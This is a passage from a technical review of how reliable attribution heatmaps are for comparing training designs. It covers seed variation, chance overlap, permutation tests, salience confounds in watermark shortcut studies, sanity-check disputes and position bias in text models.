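Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. They trained four pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in the first, only the order of the training data in the second, only the dropout in the third, and all three in the fourth. They repeated this with four batch sizes on five data sets. For the two image data sets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. For the three tabular data sets, in which each example is a list of measurements, they used a network with two hidden layers.

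Accuracy hardly varied. With all three sources varying and batches of 32, the CIFAR-10 networks averaged 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Even so, for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy gave different answers. On Fashion-MNIST, the figure was typically below 20%.

Apicella and colleagues compared two networks' heatmaps only when both networks predicted the same class, because networks that predict different classes will naturally have different heatmaps. Their measure, top-k overlap, is the fraction of the highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. If two maps share 120 of their top 300 features, the overlap is 40%. They measured overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, using four attribution methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP.

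Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Varying all three gave results similar to varying the starting weights alone. This pattern was clearest on the tabular data and much weaker on the pictures. Apicella and colleagues also varied the allowed accuracy gap between a network and the best in its pool, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. This hardly changed the overlap on pictures, so choosing models with more closely matched accuracy does not make their heatmaps more alike.

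The effect may be weaker on pictures because convolutional networks learn similar edges and textures from any starting point, but the experiment also used different architectures for pictures and tables, so it can't isolate the cause. Apicella and colleagues also suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, compared with a handful in a table. But unrelated maps would have an average of 10% of their top features in common in both cases, and having fewer values only makes that share vary more. A tendency shared by both maps, such as favouring the middle of the picture, could raise it.

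Every network in the data-order and dropout pools had the same starting weights, so these pools show variation around a single starting point. A researcher who fixes the starting weights will probably underestimate chance variation. Researchers can still use paired seeds, as long as every new pair gets new starting weights.

### Retraining only the last layers

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) found much higher agreement in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images with human ratings. They used six pretrained image networks, called backbones, and kept their weights fixed. For each backbone, they trained ten small networks, called heads, to turn the backbone's output into a rating. Each head had its own random starting weights and its own split of the images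 into training, validation and test sets.

The table shows how similar the maps were across the ten versions of each network. Overlap here means intersection over union, as it did for the brain-scan maps, not top-k overlap. LIME is an attribution method that hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap, top 5% | LIME correlation | LIME overlap, top 5% |
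|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Freezing the backbone helps explain the high Grad-CAM correlations, because the grids $A^k$ that Grad-CAM adds up are then identical in all ten versions and only their weights $\alpha_k$ can change. If most of the grids respond to a face, for example, almost any positive weights will produce a map that highlights the face. Retraining the whole network would change the grids too. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore say their figures measure the stability of the head, not of the architecture.

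A correlation of 0.99 is therefore not a suitable benchmark for fully retrained networks. It is more relevant to comparisons of training designs that retrain only the heads. Chance variation is small in those comparisons, but the training design can also change less of what the model learns.

A model that has learned the wrong thing can also produce stable heatmaps. The two VGG networks' maps were among the most stable, but these networks predicted authenticity mainly by tracking image quality, which people rated separately. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for these ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was only 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19.

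Agreement between architectures was much weaker. For Grad-CAM, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each backbone before comparing backbones, which removes much of the variation between heads, but the correlations were still low to moderate on average. They also used pixel masking, a form of occlusion that blanks out squares of three sizes around each pixel. The pixel-masking correlations between architectures were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

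The pixel-masking result is harder to interpret. Masking took so long that Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one version of each network, and therefore did not measure agreement between versions of the same network. The near-zero correlations could reflect the architectures, chance differences between heads or noise in fine-grained maps. The Grad-CAM comparison is better evidence that architecture matters, because there they also measured agreement within each architecture.

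### How much unrelated maps overlap

An overlap score also needs a lower reference point, since two unrelated maps will share some pixels by accident. Suppose each map marks a fraction $q$ of the pixels, independently of the other. On average, a fraction $q$ of the pixels marked in one map will also be marked in the other, which is $q^2$ of the whole picture. The two maps together mark $2q - q^2$ of the picture, so the expected intersection over union is about

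$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

| Pixels marked in each map | Expected top-k overlap | Expected intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |

By this standard, even DenseNet161's overlap of 0.41 for the top 5% of pixels is far above chance.

These are averages, and a single pair of coarse maps can be far from them. On a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid, the top 10% is about five cells. Two sets of five cells chosen at random share at least one cell 43% of the time and at least two 7% of the time. One shared cell is an overlap of 20%, so that much overlap on a single picture is unremarkable. Averaging over many pictures makes the figure more reliable.

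Heatmaps from different models tend to overlap more than randomly chosen pixels, because the maps can respond to the same structures in a picture. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after all its weights had been randomised. The rank correlation was still 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. A correlation of 0.2 between maps from two designs may therefore come mostly from the picture itself.

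A researcher can also estimate accidental agreement by comparing maps of different pictures. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) did this in *AtomEx* for a method that divides a picture into recurring parts, such as the wheels and windows of a bus. They trained the explanation method with different seeds on the same frozen classifier. The maps matched on 73% and 87% of pixels in two comparisons. When they paired one seed's map with a map of a different picture, 29% and 35% of pixels still matched. These figures measure variation in the explanation method, not the classifier, but the same check works for heatmaps from retrained classifiers. It captures agreement that comes from tendencies common to all the maps, such as favouring the centre, but not agreement that comes from the particular picture.

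The similarity between maps from different designs can then be compared with two reference values: the similarity of unrelated maps and the similarity of maps from models trained on the same design. Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's study lacks the second value.

### Testing a difference between designs

A permutation test shows whether the designs differ by more than chance. It asks how often a random relabelling of the models would produce a difference as large as the observed one. For two designs with independently seeded models, the procedure is as follows:

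1. Train several models per design, changing every source of randomness each time.
2. Make heatmaps of the same test pictures with every model, explaining the same class throughout.
3. For each pair of models, calculate the distance between their maps of each picture, such as 1 minus the correlation, and average it over the pictures. Each pair then has a single distance.
4. Average the distances between models of the same design, then those between models of different designs, and subtract the first average from the second.
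5. Reassign the design labels to the models in every possible way, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate the difference each time.
6. The p-value is the fraction of assignments, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Anderson (2001) developed a general test of this kind for ecology. It works with any symmetric table of distances, so researchers can use any of the usual measures for comparing whole maps. If they already suspect a cue, a simpler statistic is the average region share in one design minus the average in the other.

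The number of models limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose the researcher predicts that the watermark's region share will be higher in the confounded design, and so uses a one-sided test. With three seeds per design, the six models can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five seeds per design, the ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

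Suppose the region shares are 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0 in three confounded models and 1.9, 1.8 and 1.6 in three balanced ones. No other assignment of the six values to the two groups gives the confounded group a higher average, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the 1.9 had been 2.05, one other assignment would have given a larger difference, and the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.1. With three seeds per design, a single overlapping model is therefore enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

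The distance test needs more models, because swapping the names of the two designs leaves every distance unchanged. Phipson and Smyth note in *permp*, a manual page for their statistical software, that a two-sided test with equal groups has only half as many distinct permutations. The smallest possible p-value for the distance test is therefore 1/10 with three seeds per design and 1/126 with five. To reach the 5% level, the test needs at least four seeds per design, which give a minimum of 1/35.

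With 20 models per design, there are more than 100 billion assignments, so software tries a random sample of them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that researchers often calculate the p-value incorrectly in this case. If none of 9,999 random assignments produces a difference as large as the observed one, the p-value is 1/10,000, not zero, because the real assignment counts too.

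Models paired by seed require a different test, because two models with the same starting weights may resemble each other. The researcher can swap labels only within a pair. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, uses this test for models with matching seeds. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 label assignments, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A paired test therefore needs more models than an unpaired one to reach a very small p-value.

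### Why the model is the unit

The test relabels whole models, keeping each model's maps together, because a training design applies to the whole model. PRIMER-e's *Test by permutation*, a statistics guide for ecologists, gives the same rule for ecological samples, where the measurements from each sample have to stay together.

Testing one model per design on 1,000 pictures gives one independent result per design, not 1,000. Suppose two models came from the same design, but one happened to learn headlights and the other wheels. Their maps would differ in the same way on almost every picture, so a test across pictures would give a tiny p-value. Retraining them might reverse the result. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) makes this point about its own accuracy tests. Its permutations exchanged two networks' predictions on individual test pictures,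 so it describes the results as comparisons of trained models, not architectures.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives an example from language models, where treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05.

More pictures can't make up for too few models. Suppose a region's importance varies between models of the same design with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and that each model also has independent variation from picture to picture with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $S$ models and $N$ pictures, the standard error of the design's average is

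$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SN}}$$

If $\sigma_m$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_e$ is 1, one model and 100 pictures give a standard error of 0.22. Using 10,000 pictures reduces it only to 0.20, while training five models and keeping 100 pictures reduces it to 0.10.

### Choosing pictures and reporting the spread

Some attribution methods are themselves random. LIME hides different superpixels each time it runs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, often by sampling. To separate this randomness from the variation caused by retraining, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) changes the model's seed while fixing the explanation method's, then does the reverse. On two small data sets, retraining generally caused more disagreement, while on two larger ones SHAP's own randomness caused more. Averaging maps from several runs on each model reduces the method's noise, but the repeated runs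 don't count as extra models.

The choice of test pictures also affects the result. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) started with 200 text classifiers per data set, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and compared them only on texts that they all labelled the same way. It used LRP, which is deterministic, so the attribution method added no randomness. This selection separates differences in explanation from differences in prediction, but it also excludes ambiguous examples. In a watermark experiment, it could exclude the pictures on which the watermark changes the answer. Researchers can keep those pictures by explaining the same class in every model.

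Researchers should report the variation within each design separately. Suppose half of the balanced models and 90% of the confounded models learn to use the watermark, and count a pair of models as different if only one of the two uses it. Two balanced models differ 50% of the time and two confounded models 18% of the time. A balanced and a confounded model also differ 50% of the time, so a researcher who measured variation only in the balanced design would find no effect. The average within the two designs is 34%, which is 16 percentage points lower than the 50% between them. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing averaged maps together with a measure of spread, such as how often each feature ranks among the most important. Here, that measure would show directly that the watermark ranks highly in more of the confounded models.

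A comparison with five seeds per design would often miss this effect. Even if all five confounded models and only two of the five balanced ones used the watermark, the one-sided p-value would be 21/252, or 0.08. With 20 models per design, and the expected 18 confounded and 10 balanced models using the watermark, it would be about 0.007. Fewer models are needed when the effect is large or when the summary measure varies little between seeds, as the partial correlations did in Achara and colleagues' test on faces with a very strong shortcut. If a comparison with few models finds no significant difference, the designs may still have taught the models different things.

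## When heatmaps follow the picture and not the model

A watermark is usually brighter than its surroundings and has sharp edges, so it is visually salient, meaning that it stands out in the picture whatever a model has learned. If an attribution method tends to highlight bright or sharp-edged areas, it will highlight the watermark even when the model doesn't use it. The copyright tag on the horse photographs was both salient and predictive, so a bright corner in the heatmap could reflect either the method's bias or the model's use of the tag. Separating the two requires models trained on images with the same watermark, but with differences in how well it predicts the class.

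### One watermark under three designs

Clark and colleagues trained such models on the confounded (80% of dogs and 20% of cats watermarked), balanced and clean versions of their photographs. The watermark sits near the top of the picture and covers 12% of the pixels. For each design, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, one for each combination of five data splits and five random seeds.

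The table shows how well each design's models performed on each kind of test set. The figures are AUCs for telling dogs from cats.

| Training design | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

A model that used only the watermark would reach an AUC of 0.8 on confounded pictures and 0.5 on balanced ones. The confounded models did better than this, so they must also have used the animals. But their AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, while the balanced models' AUC hardly changed. The confounded models had therefore learned to use the watermark, and a heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should show this.

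Clark and colleagues set out what three explanations of the heatmaps would predict. If heatmaps reflect how informative a cue was in training, the watermark's region share should be much higher in the confounded models than in the others. If heatmaps reflect novelty, the share should be high only in the clean models, which had never seen a watermark. If heatmaps reflect salience, the share should be high under every design, but only on test pictures with the watermark.

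They used five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients at randomly sampled points. The LRP variants were LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator for stability, and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts at each ReLU.

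As controls, they measured the region share in two maps that involve no model. One uses the picture's pixel values as importance scores. The other uses a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero in an even area and large at an edge.

The next table gives the average region share for cat pictures, first with the watermark and then without it.

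| Map | Confounded models | Balanced models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38, 1.06 | 1.36, 1.08 | 1.82, 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89, 1.11 | 1.72, 1.03 | 2.44, 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87, 1.10 | 1.70, 1.03 | 2.38, 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97, 1.17 | 1.76, 1.08 | 2.32, 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11, 1.01 | 1.77, 0.99 | 3.18, 1.13 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 |
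| Picture itself (no model) | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 |

With most methods, the two shares are near 2 and 1 under every design. For the balanced models, four of the five methods give a share between 1.70 and 1.77, about the same as the edge filter's 1.79. The pattern was the same for dog pictures and in an experiment where the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

The clean models have the highest shares, so novelty probably contributes as well. Someone who compared only the confounded and clean models would wrongly conclude that the clean models relied more on the watermark. The watermark disturbed the clean models a little (their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 on the balanced pictures), but it disturbed the confounded models much more.

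### How much the training design explains

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in region share each factor explained. With all three designs pooled, whether the test picture contained the watermark explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε). The training design explained between 8% and 31%, mostly because the clean models differ from the rest. With only the confounded and balanced designs included, it explained just 2% or 3%. They conclude that the salience of structures in the test picture affects importance more than anything the model learned.

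The 3% figure understates the effect of training because the calculation includes unmarked pictures, on which both designs have a share of about 1. Including them adds a lot of variance between marked and unmarked pictures but almost no difference between designs. The means and standard errors in Clark and colleagues' supplement imply that, on marked pictures alone, the choice between confounded and balanced training accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance with LRP-αβ and a tenth with Integrated Gradients. Those fractions are for scores averaged over five models, and maps from single models would vary more.

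The design effect is also consistent. On marked pictures, the confounded models had a higher share than the balanced ones with all five methods, for both cats and dogs. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶, but they were calculated with pictures as the independent units, and there were only five models per design. Agreement between the five methods also adds only limited support, because all five were applied to the same models.

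Another limitation is the use of absolute scores, which hides whether positive and negative scores cancel out. In Integrated Gradients, completeness means that adding a watermark to a picture changes the sum of its signed scores by exactly the change in output. Any new positive and negative scores therefore cancel out if the model ignores the watermark, but not if the watermark pushes the model towards "dog". With absolute values, the heatmap can show the same bright watermark in both cases.

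The study also left the attribution software at its default settings and used one kind of network, with three convolutional layers. Clark and colleagues argue that tuning a method usually requires knowing the right answer in advance, and a researcher looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know it. Their five methods did not include occlusion or Grad-CAM, which had the largest contrast between models in Yang and Kim's benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about those two methods.

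### Reversing the colour code

The watermark brightens the picture and adds edges. To find out which matters more, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant the brightest and 1 the darkest. This does not change how a picture looks or the absolute output of the edge filter, and the models' AUCs stayed almost the same.

The heatmaps changed considerably. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the region share under all three designs. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the share in the confounded and balanced models and made no visible difference in the clean ones. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, it still raised the share, so the two variants of LRP showed opposite effects for the same watermark.

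Heatmaps follow the picture partly because many methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) shows that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the output rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If brightness is instead encoded in reverse, and the model is adjusted so that it responds to the picture as before, the same pixel has a value of 0.2 and a gradient of −0.5. Its score is then 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1, a quarter of the original size.

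The reversal is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it first appears, because a baseline of zero means a black picture in the usual code and a white one in the inverted code. The two scores therefore compare the image with different references. With a baseline of 1, which is black in the inverted code, the score would be (0.2 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.4 again. Still, a researcher who uses the default baseline may not notice that this choice determines whether bright or dark structures receive more importance. Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel's value, which fits its different behaviour. LRP-αβ does use pixel values, so the multiplier can't explain why it was also an exception.

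### A cue that covers the whole picture

Clark and colleagues' second study used lightness as the cue. They took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded design, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced design, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The baseline design used a standard range of lightness for every picture.

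The confounded models learned this shortcut even more strongly. Their AUC was 0.968 on confounded pictures but 0.643 on balanced ones, whereas the balanced models scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on all three test sets.

The heatmap measure was the average importance of the lightness channel divided by the average for all three channels. For four of the methods, it was highest for brightened pictures and lowest for darkened ones, regardless of the model's training design. The raw pixel values show the same order. But darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle, so a map that reflected the learned association would have shown higher importance for lightness in both kinds of picture.

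In the confounded models, Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in darkened and brightened pictures than in normal ones, with no noticeable difference in the other models. LRP-αβ followed the picture's brightness under every design, but the gap between bright and dark pictures was wider in the confounded models. Deconvolution's success in distinguishing the confounded models here doesn't make it reliable in general, because its watermark maps were no better than those of the other methods at separating the confounded and balanced designs.

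### Subtracting what the picture contributes

The watermark study contains the measurements needed to remove much of the effect of salience. Let $S$ be the region share, with one label for the training design and another for whether the test picture has the watermark. The two-by-two contrast is

$$C = (S_{\text{confounded, marked}} - S_{\text{confounded, unmarked}}) - (S_{\text{balanced, marked}} - S_{\text{balanced, unmarked}})$$

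Each bracket gives the rise in region share when the watermark appears. If salience adds the same amount under both designs, it cancels, and $C$ contains only the part of the rise that depends on training. For a map that involves no model, such as the output of an edge filter, $C$ is exactly zero. Clark and colleagues' published averages give these values:

| Map | Rise in confounded models, cats | Rise in balanced models, cats | Contrast, cats | Contrast, dogs |
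|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LRP-ε | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

With Integrated Gradients, the balanced models show 88% of the rise seen in the confounded ones. Someone who looked only at a confounded model's map would attribute all of the watermark's brightness to the shortcut. LRP-αβ has the largest contrast, about three times that of the other methods on cats, and may be the most useful of the five for this comparison.

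If the clean models were the reference instead of the balanced ones, the contrast for Integrated Gradients on cats would be 0.78 − 1.27 = −0.49, because the clean models had no watermarks in their training data. The balanced models are the better reference, although they may still need to process the watermark to detect the animal underneath.

A contrast of 0.09 could also have arisen by chance during training. The standard errors that Clark and colleagues published measure only variation between pictures, so checking this requires a permutation test on the rise in each model.

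Even when the contrast exceeds chance, salience may multiply the effect of training instead of adding to it. If a bolder watermark doubled the rise under both designs, the contrast would double too, even if the models relied on the watermark no more than before. Contrasts for cues that differ in salience are therefore not directly comparable.

The contrast can also remove part of a real shortcut. When the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is evidence for "cat", so a confounded model may use that area on unmarked pictures too. On cat pictures without the watermark, the region share with Integrated Gradients was 1.11 in the confounded models and 1.03 in the balanced ones. If this difference comes from the shortcut, the contrast subtracts it. Reporting all four averages alongside $C$ would let readers see the difference.

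### Random weights and shuffled labels

Before the watermark study, researchers were already concerned about heatmaps that resemble the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing useful.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down to the input, and makes a new map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised.

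The other test in effect uses an extreme training design. Adebayo and colleagues kept the same pictures as in the normal design but shuffled the training labels, so that no property of a picture predicted its label. A balanced design does this for only one cue. They trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance.

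On handwritten digits, the gradient maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Integrated Gradients maps also kept the digit's shape, but many signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a tiny network to show why edges appear in gradient heatmaps. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an even area, these units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, which changes the gradient. Edges can therefore appear in the heatmap even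 when the filter's weights are random.

### Disputes about the tests

In a workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection in *A Note about*. They traced the result for Integrated Gradients to a comparison that used absolute scores, ignoring their signs, and included pixels that were bound to score zero.

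Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels all score zero for any network, which pushes the rank correlation between two maps close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers and ignoring the signs gives almost the same correlation, 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps fell to zero.

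*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded to this criticism by reporting results for both signed and absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the visual resemblance persisted. Both sides were therefore right about different maps. The signed scores depend on the weights, but Clark and colleagues measured absolute values, and a picture of those can hide the dependence.

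Kokhlikyan and colleagues then removed the multiplier from Integrated Gradients, which roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps made before and after randomisation. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead modified LRP and the product of gradient and input so that their maps lost most of the picture's structure when the weights were random.

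The choice of task also affects the result. In a picture of one centred digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight and also the only thing there, so a random network's map may show it too. That overlap is weak evidence about the attribution method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore created tasks in which the relevant part of the picture varied. They added a rectangle or circle to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In a further task, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label.

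In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test it had failed on the usual tasks. This seems to conflict with Yang and Kim's benchmark, where the dog's outline in guided backpropagation maps changed little as the dog became less informative, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Yona and Greenfeld used well-separated objects that were either completely relevant or completely irrelevant, and they judged example maps by eye. A method might succeed on such tasks and still miss a gradual change in how much a model relies on a cue.

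Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the tests to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which did poorly in such rankings. They first argue that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and maps of random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so they appear to have changed completely. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

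They also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake matter, so an accurate map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Areas with strong activity also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution. The less active group's contribution will match or exceed it only about 6% of the time.

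Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that stayed similar was correct. They accept randomisation tests for checking whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not for ranking methods. In their own occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order from the randomisation tests.

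Even whether a heatmap method passes or fails a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with built-in heatmaps. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation between patches was negative. Smooth maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a variant of LRP before and after randomisation of a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but an SSIM between 0.45 and 0.56.

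*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats LRP as a set of paths from the output back to the pixels and measures how much the distribution of those paths changes when the weights are randomised. The distribution changed almost as much as it would between unrelated networks, but the maps kept some of their structure. The rank correlation after full randomisation was 0.45 for an LRP-type map on a vision transformer and 0.34 for LRP-ε on VGG-16, and the paper concludes that "the map-level failure stands". Information about the weights can therefore be present in the backward calculation and disappear when the software adds up the paths that end at each pixel.

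*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. They are a weak test of whether a method can compare training designs. A network with random weights can't tell a cat from a dog, whereas confounded and balanced networks both can, and they differ in how much they use one cue. A method may therefore pass the randomisation tests and still barely distinguish those two designs. A balanced design with a planted cue tests the method on a difference of the relevant size.

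### Words and positions

Attribution maps for text behave differently under randomisation from those for images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts. When they randomised the model, its Integrated Gradients maps changed even with the multiplier. A language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and the software adds the scores for these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, which removes most of the multiplier's effect.

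Attribution methods can still have biases of their own on text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases with a text version of the shuffled-label design. They generated sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in random order and gave each sequence a random label. One data set contained only full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences from each data set, with ten random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance on new sequences.

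For every test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token had the highest importance. If no position were favored, each of the 20 would hold that token in about 5% of the sequences. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.66 with ModernBERT and strongly favoured the first token. LIME's distance was only 0.07. Integrated Gradients was fairly even across positions, at 0.16, but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three data sets and the same amount on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

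These preferences don't come entirely from the attribution methods. A model that has memorised random labels may have become sensitive to the first token, and a map that highlights that token would then be partly right. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so the models alone can't explain the pattern. In every combination of model and data set, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others also spread them least evenly. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased, though two methods can also disagree because they measure different things.

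The next task, recognising whether a text describes causes and effects, was one the models could learn. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so every sentence was first, second and third equally often. If one phrase decides the answer, such as "as a result of", the highest score should move with it, and each position should contain the top-scoring word a third of the time.

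Both models classified almost all the texts correctly, and the position bias was much smaller than with random labels. BERT's maps gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, which had no causal phrase. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. An explanation method's own bias seems to affect the maps less when the text contains a clear cue than when the evidence is weak or missing.

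Reordering the test texts helps when comparing training designs. Suppose one design always puts a suspicious phrase in the first sentence and another spreads it evenly across positions. If the researcher tests both models only on texts that begin with the phrase, an explanation method that favours early words will highlight it in both. Moving the phrase through every position in the test texts and averaging the maps reduces this effect. Comparing the maps position by position also shows whether the first model gives the phrase extra importance only where it appeared in training.

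## Features that heatmaps miss or wrongly suggest

A heatmap can reflect a model accurately and still mislead a reader about the training data. One cause is the suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. A suppressor can be bright in the maps of one training design and dark in those of another without being a shortcut in either. Conversely, a model sometimes relies on a cue that its heatmap hardly shows.

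### A feature that helps without predicting the label

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d$ is random noise that has nothing to do with $y$. A model receives two features:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

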